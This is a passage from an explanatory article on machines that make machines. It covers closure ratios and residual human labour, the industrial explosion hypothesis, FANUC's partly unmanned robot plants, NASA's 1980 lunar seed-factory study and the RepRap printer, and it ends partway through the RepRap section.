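# Robots and factory equipment made by automated production: when the loop closes and how to measure it

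## Automating factories in general and automating the making of machines

Factory automation is the use of machines to do factory work that people would otherwise do. Most of it is in plants that make consumer goods such as cars, food, clothing and phones. A smaller part is in plants that make equipment for other plants, such as robots, motors, transformers and machine tools (the lathes, milling machines and presses that cut and shape metal into parts). Automation saves labour in both kinds of plant, but only the savings in equipment plants make factories cheaper to build and so increase their number.

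Fully automating a shoe factory makes shoes cheaper, but a second shoe factory still needs stitching and moulding machines from a machine builder, who employs workers. Fully automating a machine-tool factory also makes further machine-tool factories cheaper, because machine tools are a large part of their equipment. The first plant can help equip a second, the two can help equip two more, and each costs less than the last. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, describes this as a "regenerative effect" that sets in when automated equipment makes the components of automated equipment. It also uses the term "superautomation", taken from work that Albus published in 1976.

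The example makes the machine-tool factory look more self-sufficient than it is. The factory also needs castings, bearings, control electronics, electricity and a building, and it makes few of these itself. If supplying them still takes workers, building the second factory still depends on workers further up the supply chain. A whole group of industries, rather than a single factory, could multiply without people. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues similarly that a single robot probably could not copy itself, but that an array of machines spread over many factories, making parts for machines that make parts for machines, could do so collectively.

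Most of those machines would not look like robots either. *Toward deep automation* compares 1,000 general-purpose robots with a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain delivers 1,000 times the throughput for the money. The essay therefore argues that the crucial step is automating the design and construction of production machines. It considers automating the assembly of these one-off machines a low priority because the job is so rare. That is reasonable for an economy that builds a production line and then runs it for years, but less so for one whose main product is production lines. A footnote acknowledges that at very large scale, mass-producing the production machines would also be worthwhile.

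### Capital goods and the industries behind them

Capital goods are goods that producers use to make other goods. Statistical offices define the category differently. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, defines fixed assets in its glossary as equipment, structures and intellectual property used repeatedly in production over an extended period. The definition includes owner-occupied houses by convention but excludes consumer durables, so a van counts if a bakery owns it but not if a family does. *Industry producing capital goods*, a definition from the French statistical office INSEE, instead lists industries that make ships, aircraft, trains, mechanical equipment, and electrical and electronic equipment. The list does not include steel mills, building firms or power stations, and it belongs to a classification that went out of use after 2007.

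That list is too short for the question of whether machines could multiply without workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, traces the chain of inputs. Steelmakers need ore, coal and power. Machine builders need that steel, along with plastics and electronic parts, and anyone putting up a factory needs their machines as well as steel and concrete. The number of machines could not keep doubling for long if the output of steel, cement and power did not grow. The capital-goods sector here therefore means the industries that make capital goods and those that supply their materials, parts and energy.

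Robots are a small part of this sector. In a shorter account for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses input–output tables, the official tables of what each industry buys from every other, to find that the robots and chips needed to replace all workers would be a small fraction of a fully automated economy's output. Most of the output would be machinery, materials, energy and factories. Much of ordinary economic life falls outside this sector, and Binder argues that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast such an economy could grow.

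### People inside the loop

Industry as a whole already copies itself. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrialised nation as a self-replicating, growing "organism" of humans and machines. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the same NASA study, concludes that an economy's machines, with people running them, can clearly make every kind of part they contain. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote Friedman's existence proof that the factories of the United States must be able to produce more of their own kind, since the existing ones had to come from somewhere.

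Some critics have objected that such an economy includes people and would soon cease to exist if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all of its own structure is self-replicating whether humans or computers control it. That is reasonable as a definition, but the objection matters for growth, because a country can add factories as fast as it can build them, while a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. How much human work the loop needs, and whether that amount can fall to zero, are still open questions.

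In 1982 Freitas and Gilbreath thought it highly unlikely that people would disappear from industry on Earth in the near term. They predicted that some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected, that people would keep doing them because it was cheaper, and that superautomation would proceed only as far as it was profitable. They thought a purely mechanical system would have its main advantage in places where workers cannot easily live. Binder thinks machines would be more economical almost everywhere once AI could do the thinking. Binder's example is a hypothetical $30,000 robot that would pay for itself in six weeks by replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, assuming it could do everything the worker does.

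### Closure of what, and in what unit

Engineers who study self-copying systems use the word closure for the degree to which a system can make everything it needs to copy itself. The NASA team distinguished matter closure (the system can obtain and shape all its materials), energy closure (it can power itself) and information closure (it can control every step). Parts closure is a kind of matter closure. A factory has it if it can make every part it contains, including the parts of its machines, down to the last screw. The paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* specifies that parts closure must also cover the tools for making the components.

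That requirement could go on forever, since each new tool has parts of its own. According to *Feasibility*, the list of parts is finite if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. For example, if a system starts with 1,000 parts and each requires an average of half a new part, the total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, or 2,000. If each part requires an average of one or more new parts, the list never ends and full closure is impossible. A finite list settles only whether the system can make each part. The system must also make enough of them, and fast enough, and the NASA team treated these as separate requirements.

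Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit shows how easily one kind of closure can be mistaken for another. Ford began building it in 1918, supplied it from the company's own mines, forests and plantations, and made its own iron, steel, glass, tires and engines there. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure of parts and assembly in making automobiles. But that figure is about the parts of a car. It doesn't establish whether the Rouge could have made its own furnaces and presses, or mean that the complex ran without workers.

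Labour closure means that capital goods are made with no human work at any stage of the supply chain. It is not on NASA's list. The team had chosen to concentrate on unmanned systems, so their scheme treats outside help from people mostly as a gap in information closure, for example when operators on Earth steer a lunar factory by remote control. In an ordinary factory, people also do physical work. A fitter who aligns a spindle uses both judgement and dexterity, and a plant with perfect closure of parts and energy may still depend entirely on that fitter. Conversely, a plant with no employees on the floor may buy almost everything it assembles.

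A closure ratio is the share of a system's own parts or inputs that it can make, and it depends on whether one counts parts, mass, value or working hours. The NASA team considered a robot that only inserts a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. It produces a new robot each time but makes none of the parts. Mass is the natural unit for a factory on the Moon, because each kilogram launched from Earth is expensive. At 96% closure by mass, the builders need to ship only 4% of the material. This consists of bought-in parts, which the literature calls "vitamins", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. They weigh little, but Friedman pointed out that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment.

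On Earth, where freight is cheap, closure can vary widely depending on the unit used to measure it. In an invented example, a factory mines its own ore, generates its own power and makes a robot arm with 1,000 parts. The arm weighs 200 kg, costs $20,000 and takes 400 hours of human work, including work at suppliers. The factory buys 50 of the parts, which weigh 2 kg, cost $8,000 and take suppliers 120 hours. Closure is therefore 95% by count, 99% by mass, 60% by value and 70% by hours. If the factory then automates all its own work and its own costs fall from $12,000 to $2,000, closure by value falls to 20%, even though it buys the same parts, because those parts now make up most of the arm's cost. The remaining 120 hours of human work are all at suppliers. Those hours are the most relevant figure for judging whether growth must wait for workers, and closure by count or mass doesn't reflect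 them.

### Direct and total human labour

Direct human labour is the hours that people work in the plant that finishes a product. Total human labour also includes the hours that went into the product's parts, materials, energy and services, and a share of the hours that went into the machines and buildings that wear out in production. If a machine lasts ten years, about a tenth of the labour that went into it counts toward each year's output.

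A toy economy with two industries shows how automating each one changes the total human labour behind its products. Suppose making a machine takes 100 hours of direct labour and wears out a fifth of an existing machine of the same kind. Its total human labour, *h*, is 100 hours plus a fifth of *h*, so *h* = 100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125 hours. Suppose making a thousand pairs of shoes takes 40 hours of direct labour and wears out a tenth of a machine, for a total of 40 + 12.5 = 52.5 hours. If the shoe factory replaces its workers, the shoes still require 12.5 hours and the machine still requires 125. If the machine factory replaces its workers instead, the machine requires no human labour and the shoes require 40 hours, without any change in the shoe factory. Only automating the machine factory lets the stock of machines grow without more workers.

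Industries differ widely in how much of the work is done by the final producer rather than its suppliers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* estimates how many jobs $1 million of final demand supports in each of 179 industries and at their suppliers. The figures are some years old, but the differences between industries are clear enough.

| Industry | Direct jobs per $1 million | Supplier jobs per $1 million | Direct share |
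|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 53% |
| Semiconductors and electronic components | 2.96 | 2.75 | 52% |
| Metalworking machinery | 4.36 | 4.70 | 48% |
| Electric power | 1.06 | 4.23 | 20% |
| Iron and steel mills | 0.81 | 5.01 | 14% |
| Motor vehicles | 0.50 | 4.71 | 10% |

On these numbers, if a carmaker automated every job in its assembly plants, about nine-tenths of the jobs needed to make each car would remain. A builder of metalworking machinery that did the same would eliminate nearly half of the jobs needed to make its machines, but most would remain elsewhere.

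The estimates start from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*, which gives the employment that $1 million of production generates "directly and indirectly" across all industries. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the official matrix leaves out the work of replacing worn-out machines and buildings, so the institute adds its own estimate by treating all the income that goes to owners of capital as spending on replacement. Since that income includes profit, the figures in the supplier column are probably too high. The official tables can also undercount labour because they cover only domestic employment. If a plant switches to an imported gearbox, it will seem to need less labour when the work has only moved abroad.

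Residual human labour is the total human labour still needed to make a unit of new capital goods at a given date. It is often expressed as a share of the labour needed in some base year, and it is zero at labour closure.

### The industrial explosion hypothesis

The industrial explosion is the hypothesis that physical production would grow very rapidly once machines could make more machines without human labour. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Binder's version starts from the fact that nobody can manufacture workers. Extra factories today would stand idle for lack of staff, so the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of its investment on replacing what wears out. If industry could build its own workforce, it could invest far more of its output in new capacity, and Binder estimates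 that output would then double roughly every year. The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth only slowly, because the tasks that people still perform are "weak links" that hold back the rest. Binder regards forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, forecasts that full automation will not happen. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much human work will remain, and for how long.

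That makes it important to know when robot-driven industrial growth has begun. The date of this onset depends on the criterion used. It is an open question whether onset should be dated from the point when labour closure is nearly complete, meaning that making new capital goods takes almost no human work. Closure is also hard to measure for a whole economy, because the labour in a single robot comes from many firms and countries, and most of the firms don't know that their work goes into it.

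## Machine-tool and robot makers that use their own machines

Machine tools have cut parts for other machine tools since about 1800, and robots have made parts for other robots since about 1981. People have worked in both loops throughout, and the history of the two trades shows fairly precisely which jobs the machines took over and which people kept.

### The slide rest

On early lathes, a craftsman held the cutting tool against a fixed rest while the workpiece turned, so the shape of the part depended on how steady his hand was. A slide rest clamps the tool in a carriage that a screw drives along straight guides, so the part's accuracy depends on the guides and the screw instead. The French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a metal-cutting lathe with a sliding carriage around 1751, and the London toolmaker Henry Maudslay brought the slide rest into general use from about 1800. A lathe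 consists largely of shafts, screws and straight guides, so a lathe with a slide rest can cut many of the parts for another lathe.

Fitters made the first accurate surfaces by hand. They rubbed three iron plates together in pairs and removed the high spots until any two plates matched, which can happen only if all three are flat. After that, each generation of tools could be somewhat better than the last, because a mechanic could measure the errors in one screw and correct for them when cutting the next.

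In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx argued that modern industry "stood on its own feet" only once it constructed machines by machines. The first factories ran on machines that craftsmen had built by hand, so the supply of machines could grow only as fast as the number of craftsmen. Building machines by machine required a strong, easily controlled source of power, which the steam engine provided, and a way to produce exact planes, circles, cylinders and cones in metal. Marx credited the slide rest with solving the second problem, and observed that it replaced the human hand itself rather than any particular hand tool.

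Marx's earlier notes, the *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, quote Andrew Ure on how planing and drilling machines replaced filers and drillers in the machine factories, and self-acting lathes replaced turners. Machines had taken over these highly skilled jobs, but people still minded the lathes, poured the castings, fitted the parts together and dug the coal. Industry had come close to closure of tools, in the sense that its tools could make more of the same tools, but it was still far from labour closure.

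### Machine tools as seed corn

The economist Adolph Lowe built a theory of growth on the ability of machine tools to help make more machine tools, in work that culminated in *The Path of Economic Growth* (1976). A lathe can help make lathes as well as looms, while a loom only makes cloth. Lowe compared machine tools to seed corn, which a farmer can either eat or plant, and argued that the split between using them to make other equipment and using them to make more machine tools governs how fast an economy can expand.

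For example, suppose an economy has 100 machine tools, and each can build one machine every two years, so together they build 50 a year. If a machine tool lasts ten years, 10 of the 50 must replace worn-out tools, which leaves 40. If all 40 are new machine tools, the stock grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. If people want 30 looms a year, only 10 of the 40 can be machine tools, and the stock grows by 10%. Faster growth therefore requires making fewer looms for a while.

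The arithmetic assumes that workers are available. Each of the 100 tools needs a machinist, so 40% growth also requires 40% more machinists each year, which no country could keep up for long. Two centuries of machine tools making more machine tools are therefore consistent with ordinary growth rates.

In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg traced how specialist toolmakers grew out of American textile mills. The mills first built their own machinery in workshops on the premises, and some of those workshops then began selling machines to others. The toolmakers' customers came to include makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars. These businesses had little in common, but all of them had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal, which Rosenberg called "technological convergence". As a result, a solution found for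 one customer soon served the rest. Brown & Sharpe, for example, designed its universal milling machine in the 1860s to cut the grooves in drills for a musket factory, and then sold it to many other kinds of metalworking firms.

In this history, toolmakers made their tools better and cheaper by using them, but most of the growth came from a series of outside industries. Skilled people also took much of the knowledge with them when they changed employers. Both points apply to robots.

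### FANUC's unmanned factories

FANUC makes industrial robots, the servo motors that move them, and the computer numerical controls (CNCs) that run machine tools. It also makes three kinds of production machine: the Robodrill, a small machining centre; the Roboshot, which moulds plastic; and the Robocut, which cuts metal with an electrically charged wire. FANUC uses many of these capital goods to make the others.

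Japan had an explicit ambition to close the loop before FANUC opened its first robot plant. Freitas and Merkle describe a study, supported by Japan's trade ministry from 1973 to 1976, of a factory that would need a crew of ten instead of about 750 workers and would be capable of "self-reproduction". In January 1981 FANUC started up a $38 million plant where robots helped to make robots. It ran with nobody present for one or two shifts out of three. The company forecast about $70 million of output in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million after five years with 200. An ordinary machine factory would have needed more than ten times as many people.

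What happened next is unclear. Freitas and Merkle cite a report that the plant failed economically and shut down, and that FANUC revived the idea in April 1998. But the chronology in FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) lists the start of unmanned night machining in 1980 and no shutdown, and Hartley's *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (1983) describes large numbers of robots assembling motors in a new FANUC factory. More tellingly, FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* says the company first attempted full automation at a sheet-metal plant that opened in 2000 and makes cabinets for robot controllers. If so, the "unmanned" factory of 1981 ran without workers only during some shifts.

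The best-known description of FANUC dates from 2010, in a Bloomberg Businessweek profile that BLDGBLOG (2010) quoted. It describes perhaps four people on a factory floor the size of a football field and adds that "it's basically just robots reproducing themselves". FANUC's own accounts of its plants are more modest and more specific.

### How FANUC makes a robot

Machining metal parts is among the most automated stages. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant north of Tokyo that has made robot parts since September 2018. Robots pick raw workpieces out of jumbled bins with electromagnets or suction, and driverless carts move parts between stages. The plant has 13 machining cells, each with four to six machine tools tended by four to six robots, for a total of 52 to 78 robots. Cameras find each part, and if a camera fails to find one, the cell tries again instead of stopping.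 After machining, one large robot holds the part while a smaller one removes the burrs. A conveyor then carries the parts to the robot factory next door. FANUC says that visual inspection and the inspection of screws are still hard to automate.

Sources differ on how long such cells can run unattended. FANUC's chronology gives 720 hours, or thirty days, for cells that it put into use in 2002. Freitas and Merkle give 72 hours for a cell announced in June of that year, which may be the same claim with a zero missing. Both figures describe a cell's capability rather than the average performance of FANUC's cells. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, an undated description of the current plants, says only that unmanned machining is possible for "long hours, including nights and weekends". In October 2024, FANUC (2024) told investors that it still aimed to run its factories longer without human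 involvement.

People are involved again at the assembly stage. The table is based on FANUC's own descriptions of its plants, including *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, which covers a plant that came into full use in June 2024.

| Product | Steps that FANUC says machines do | Steps with people, or with no claim of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot parts | Picking, machining, deburring, transport | Visual and screw inspection |
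| Servo-motor parts | Everything from material supply to shipping | None described |
| Servo amplifiers | All assembly and testing | None described |
| Robots | Transport to the test area, testing | Assembly |
| Robodrills | Assembly of tool changers | Spindle assembly, by workers and robots together |
| Roboshots and Robocuts | Monitoring of tests | Assembly of heavy parts, by workers and robots together |

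Freitas and Merkle reported in 2004 that a two-armed FANUC robot assembled smaller robots and an automated system assembled the larger ones. FANUC's current description of the robot factory, however, covers only what happens after assembly. The company does claim full automation for amplifiers, so the omission probably means that people still do much of the robot assembly.

The loops among these plants are real but incomplete. Roboshots mould plastic parts for servo motors, and every Roboshot contains servo motors. A line of Robodrills machines motor parts, and such motors go into Robodrills and the robots that load them. But the motor-parts plant also relies on lathes and cylindrical grinders, which are not among FANUC's products, so other toolmakers presumably supply them.

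Other machine builders divide the work in a similar way. Freitas and Merkle report that the Japanese robot maker Yaskawa uses robots to make robot parts, and that the toolmaker Yamazaki Mazak has automated cells that machine components for the machines in those cells, but they give no staff or output figures for either. They also report that Haas Automation in California built more than 600 CNC machine tools in October 2000. Its machine shop ran two shifts, the second almost unattended, while assembly ran only one, when people were at work.

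### FANUC's staff and suppliers

FANUC employed 10,113 people at the end of March 2025, according to its *Integrated Report*, up 60% from 6,327 nine years earlier. Annual sales rose only 28% over the same period, from ¥623 billion to ¥797 billion, so sales per employee fell by about a fifth even though the company was automating its plants throughout. Exchange rates, prices and the mix of products also changed, so this comparison doesn't measure hours per robot, but it suggests that FANUC wasn't close to running without people. Sales reached a record ¥858 billion the following year, according to Quartr's *Fanuc (6954) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

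Many of these people work away from the factory floor. FANUC says engineers make up more than 30% of its employees, and it has more than 2,300 service and support staff worldwide. Even a robot assembled by machines needs people to design, sell and install it, and to repair it for as long as the customer keeps it. A count of direct human labour in the plant misses most of this work.

It also leaves out the suppliers. FANUC's *Factories* and the plant descriptions cover controls, motors, amplifiers, sensors, die castings, pressed parts, plastic parts, cabinets and paint, so the company makes many of its own parts, but they list no chip plant, bearing works or steel mill. In a call with investors on 31 July, FANUC (2026) said it was waiting longer for semiconductors, electrical and electronic components, and a wide range of other materials, including mechanical parts. The replication literature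 calls such bought-in items "vitamins". Without knowing their value and the hours that went into them, nobody can calculate FANUC's closure ratio or the total human labour in one of its robots.

### Why the robot stock did not explode

The world had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate the stock doubles about every eight years. China's stock doubled much faster, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024 (China Daily, 2025), but the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year through 2029.

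A shortage of robots to make robots can't be the reason. When FANUC produced its 750,000th robot, some time between 2017 and 2023, the International Federation of Robotics noted that "thousands of robots" worked in the company's plants, which made around 8,000 new ones a month. If "thousands" means 5,000, FANUC made that many robots every three weeks. If each lasts ten years, replacing them takes about 500 robots a year, or half a percent of output. A medieval farmer had to keep back a much larger share of the wheat harvest as seed, perhaps a quarter. As long as the other inputs are available, a robot maker needs to set aside very little of its output to keep producing.

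Few new robots go into making machines. In July to September 2026, members of the Japan Robot Association shipped 9,177 robots within Japan. Machinery makers took 1,047 of them, or 11%, and makers of metalworking machines took 207, according to the association's breakdown by industry (2026). The share is larger in China, where the metal and machinery industry took 78,700 of the 354,000 robots installed in 2025, or 22%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Electronics and car plants took about half.

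The evidence suggests that demand limited robot output for most of the period. Kodaira (2024), in *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots*, dates the spread of robots from 1980 and attributes the first two decades of growth to demand within Japan, where car and electronics makers were keen to automate. In the 1990s customers pressed for lower prices, and some robot makers dropped out. FANUC has repeatedly had more capacity than orders. In 2017 it planned to raise its capacity from 6,000 to 11,000 robots a month (Robotics & Automation News, *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot*, 2017), but it was making only about 8,000 a month when it produced its 750,000th robot. In October 2024 it told investors that customers were postponing or cutting investment in electric vehicles, and that it was using less of its capacity than a year before. Its robot sales fell by 13.5% in the year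 to March 2025.

Automating robot production might raise demand for robots only slightly, although the hope behind "superautomation" was that cheaper robots would create their own demand. Suppose, for illustration, that wages in the robot maker's own plant are 10% of the price of a robot, and that the robot is a third of what the customer pays for a working installation, with the rest going on grippers, fencing, programming and set-up. Automating every job in the plant would then cut the customer's bill by about 3%, which would change the minds of few factory owners who had decided against a robot.

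In 2026 the supply of purchased parts became the tighter limit on production. FANUC said in July that it had room to make more robots. Its orders for controls and motors had surged, partly from Chinese firms that machine components for humanoid robots, but deliveries lagged, and FANUC cited long waits for components as one reason. Some Chinese customers had turned to competitors in the meantime. Across the Japanese industry, robot orders in July to September also grew faster than production, rising 36% from a year earlier while production rose only 8%, according to the Japan Robot Association's *Quarterly Statistics* (2026). Some customers may have ordered early because they expected delays, as FANUC warned.

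Human work is harder to separate from demand, because it is part of why customers don't order more robots. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes for one particular product, and that people still did most electromechanical assembly, such as routing wires. A manufacturer that can't find such engineers, or whose product has a lot of wiring, has little use for a cheaper robot. FANUC's chief executive, Kenji Yamaguchi, calls the shortage of engineers capable of automation a serious issue. Leonida (2026) reports in *Robotics Growth Drives FANUC's Major Michigan Investment* that the company is opening a US training centre to address the shortage, alongside a new $90 million plant.

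There is much less evidence that a shortage of FANUC's own workers held back its output. The company added nearly 3,800 people in nine years and still had spare capacity. Its suppliers may have been short of workers, but their late shipments of chips or bearings could also reflect a lack of machines or materials, and FANUC doesn't say which caused the delays.

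## NASA's lunar factory and the RepRap printer: counting the parts a machine can make for itself

FANUC doesn't publish how much of each robot it buys from suppliers, but people who design self-copying machines on paper have to decide that share in advance. Most published closure ratios are therefore for machines that nobody has built. The best-known exception is RepRap, a small 3D printer whose designers counted the parts it could print.

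### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study machine replication seriously, after the Second World War. He imagined a machine with an arm, a controller and a memory tape, in a stockroom full of loose parts. The machine picks up a part at random, compares it with the instructions on the tape and throws it back if it is wrong. Once it has joined the right parts into a second body, it copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on.

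The copying step disposes of an old objection: that a self-copying machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's machine uses the tape twice. It follows the tape to build the body, then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, so the tape has to describe only the body. He later gave a formal proof for a more abstract version, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states. (His model of a growing economy is separate work.)

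The proof does not cover where the parts come from. Freitas and Gilbreath note that the stockroom supplies fairly advanced parts that the machine does not have to make. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, cite an estimate of 32,000 parts for the machine's chassis. The NASA team proposed taking away the ready-made parts in stages. In the first stage, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy must then assemble another. In the second, the robot also assembles other products. In the third, it gets only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and in the fourth, only ore and soil.

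Robots have managed something like the first stage. Jones and colleagues describe a 2003 robot that assembled a copy of itself from prefabricated subsystems in 135 seconds. The third stage is much harder because the robot must also make the machines that shape the metal, and all the parts of those machines.

### A factory that grows from a 100-tonne seed

The NASA team worked for ten weeks in the summer of 1980 and considered two designs for the Moon. One was a complete factory that would build full-size copies of itself nearby and might need gigawatts of power. The other would start as a 100-tonne "seed", unfold into a disc 120 metres across, and then grow outward. The team estimated the mass of each of the seed's subsystems.

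| Subsystem | Job | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio beacons that tell mobile robots where they are | 1.0 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the foundation | 12.0 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and grade soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separates soil into useful elements | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts parts and finishes them with lasers | 0.1–20.4 |
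| Assembly | Stores parts, builds machines and repairs them | 6.1–7.2 |
| Computer | Controls the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies power | 22.0 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

The ranges show how rough the design was. The lower total excludes the electronics plant, which the team listed in brackets at a few tonnes, so it covers a factory that can make its own girders and gears but not its own chips.

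The team chose 100 tonnes partly because it was about the payload of four Apollo missions. The figure also lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-copying lunar factories and 433 tonnes for an interstellar one. Another reason was that some equipment stops working well when engineers shrink it. For example, the smallest practical acid-leaching plant, which extracts elements from soil, weighs about a tonne, and the seed already needed two plants not much bigger than that.

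The team assumed a replication time of one year, which it considered reasonable, and then estimated the equipment and power needed to achieve it, including a nominal 1.7 megawatts of power. That year counts only working time. The report's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in the dark about half the time.

The results also depend heavily on whether the factories are assumed to work together. If each factory builds only its own copy, the number doubles every working year, and one seed becomes 512 factories by the tenth. If all the factories work together on each new copy, two finish it in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on. The doubling time falls to about 0.69 working years, and there are 12,367 factories at the end of the tenth year. The team's forecast of a million tonnes of output a year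 within ten years depends on this second case. It requires that doubling the number of machines always halves the time needed to build a factory, which is doubtful for any job whose steps have to happen in order.

The study gives figures for closure by mass but none for labour, because the team did not estimate the human hours needed for making the imported parts or for any remote control from Earth.

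### What NASA's closure figures measure

The 90 to 96% closure figure in the NASA study comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves, so it doesn't describe the lunar factory. For its own design, the team made a narrower calculation of whether lunar soil contains enough of each chemical element.

The method starts with an extraction ratio, *R*, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of finished machine:

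*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the machine, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction the refinery recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Suppose a machine is half iron and 1% copper. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so *R* for iron is 0.5 / (0.93 × 0.132), or about 4. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so *R* for copper is about 750. If the factory extracts every element from the same soil, the one with the highest *R* determines how much it must dig. The copper would require more than 180 times as much soil as the iron.

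The team ran the calculation for three lists of elements. A machine containing 84 elements in the proportions that American industry used would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. A shorter list of 28 elements would need 1,631 kg, and the 18 elements in the lunar factory's own design would need 45 kg. In all three cases, the factory could reach 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. The last tenth of the material accounts for nearly all of the digging, and Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it might well be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest from Earth.

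Designers can raise closure by changing the machine as well as by processing more soil. The lunar factory's wire, for instance, is aluminium insulated with spun basalt, so it needs no copper. *Are self replicating machines feasible* similarly argues for using standard parts, on the grounds that the parts list grows exponentially with the number of unique parts.

None of this shows that the factory could make its own parts. Silicon, the main ingredient of microchips, makes up a fifth of the soil, so it ranks among the easiest materials to supply in a calculation by element. But microchips are among the "vitamins" the team expected to send from Earth.

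### Imports double whenever the factories do

At 95% closure by mass, each 100-tonne copy of a factory needs 5 tonnes of imports, which is easy to supply for the first few copies. Going from two factories to four takes 10 tonnes, and going from four to eight takes 20. The tenth doubling adds 512 factories and takes 2,560 tonnes, more than 25 times the mass of the original seed. Higher closure reduces the imports each factory needs, but total imports still have to grow as fast as the number of factories.

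If they can't, growth stops being exponential. For example, rockets that deliver 50 tonnes a year could supply only ten new factories a year, however many already exist. Raising closure to 99% increases the limit to 50 factories a year, but this fivefold increase postpones the limit by only about 2.3 doublings, since 2^2.3 is about 5.

The human work needed to make the imported parts grows in the same way. If those parts take 1,000 hours per tonne, each copy needs 5,000 hours, and the total doubles whenever the number of factories does. The suppliers could keep their workforce constant only by halving the hours per tonne with each doubling.

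Closure of 95% is less of an achievement than it sounds. According to Freitas and Merkle, the computer scientist Raj Reddy predicted in 1995 that "95% self-replicating systems" would be within technological reach in twenty years. Such a system could multiply the value of a supply of chips many times over, but the supply would still limit its growth.

### The last few per cent

NASA engineers Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues later modeled this problem in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). Their model starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment on the Moon: excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. This set is too simple to copy itself, so it makes a cruder set, 2.5 times as heavy, from poor alloys. Later generations become more sophisticated. The share of electronics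 made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth.

Those percentages are targets for electronics alone, which make up about 390 kg of the first set, or 5% of its mass. An industry that made everything except electronics would therefore have about 95% closure by mass. When Metzger and colleagues ran their model without electronics or chip production on the Moon, the mass of imports grew exponentially, and they concluded that chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. With full closure, the total mass launched from Earth over the programme was 12 tonnes in a slow scenario and 41 tonnes in a fast one.

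To make that last 5%, the robots in the model need dust-free laboratories for electronics manufacturing. To put these up, the third generation has to build 80 tonnes of construction machinery, and the fourth has to set aside another 10 tonnes of metal. The total, which excludes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, is almost twelve times the mass of the first set.

The model also optimistically assumes that each 3D printer produces 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while the commercial machines of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the lower speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years to produce the next one. People also do much of the early work by operating the lunar robots from Earth, and this workforce has to grow with the number of robots until the machines can act on their own.

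Electronics are even harder for smaller systems to make. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a spacecraft of under 100 kg that could copy 70% of its own mass and would carry the microchips for its copies from Earth. They found that the available machines for printing solar cells and electronics were complex and weighed more than 100 kg each. Because each machine is heavier than the whole probe, a probe this small can't get close to full closure.

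### RepRap and the 48% figure

RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper", began at the University of Bath in Britain around 2004. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer, wanted to avoid the need for full closure by dividing the work between machines, which are good at making accurate parts repeatedly, and people, who are good at assembling them. He compared the arrangement to flowers and bees because people would help the printer reproduce and it would make them useful things in return.

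The printer melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. Bowyer's team preferred this to cutting metal because printing needs very little force, so the machine doesn't need a massive cast base. They ruled out processes that use lasers or inkjet heads, since a printer was unlikely to make either. Any parts the printer couldn't make had to be cheap and widely available.

A commercial 3D printer made the plastic parts for Darwin, the first production model, in 2007. Darwin then printed a set of parts for a second machine. On 29 May 2008, the second machine printed a part for itself, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. People assembled the machines. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* credits Vik Olliver, a member of the team in Auckland, with printing and assembling the copied parts.

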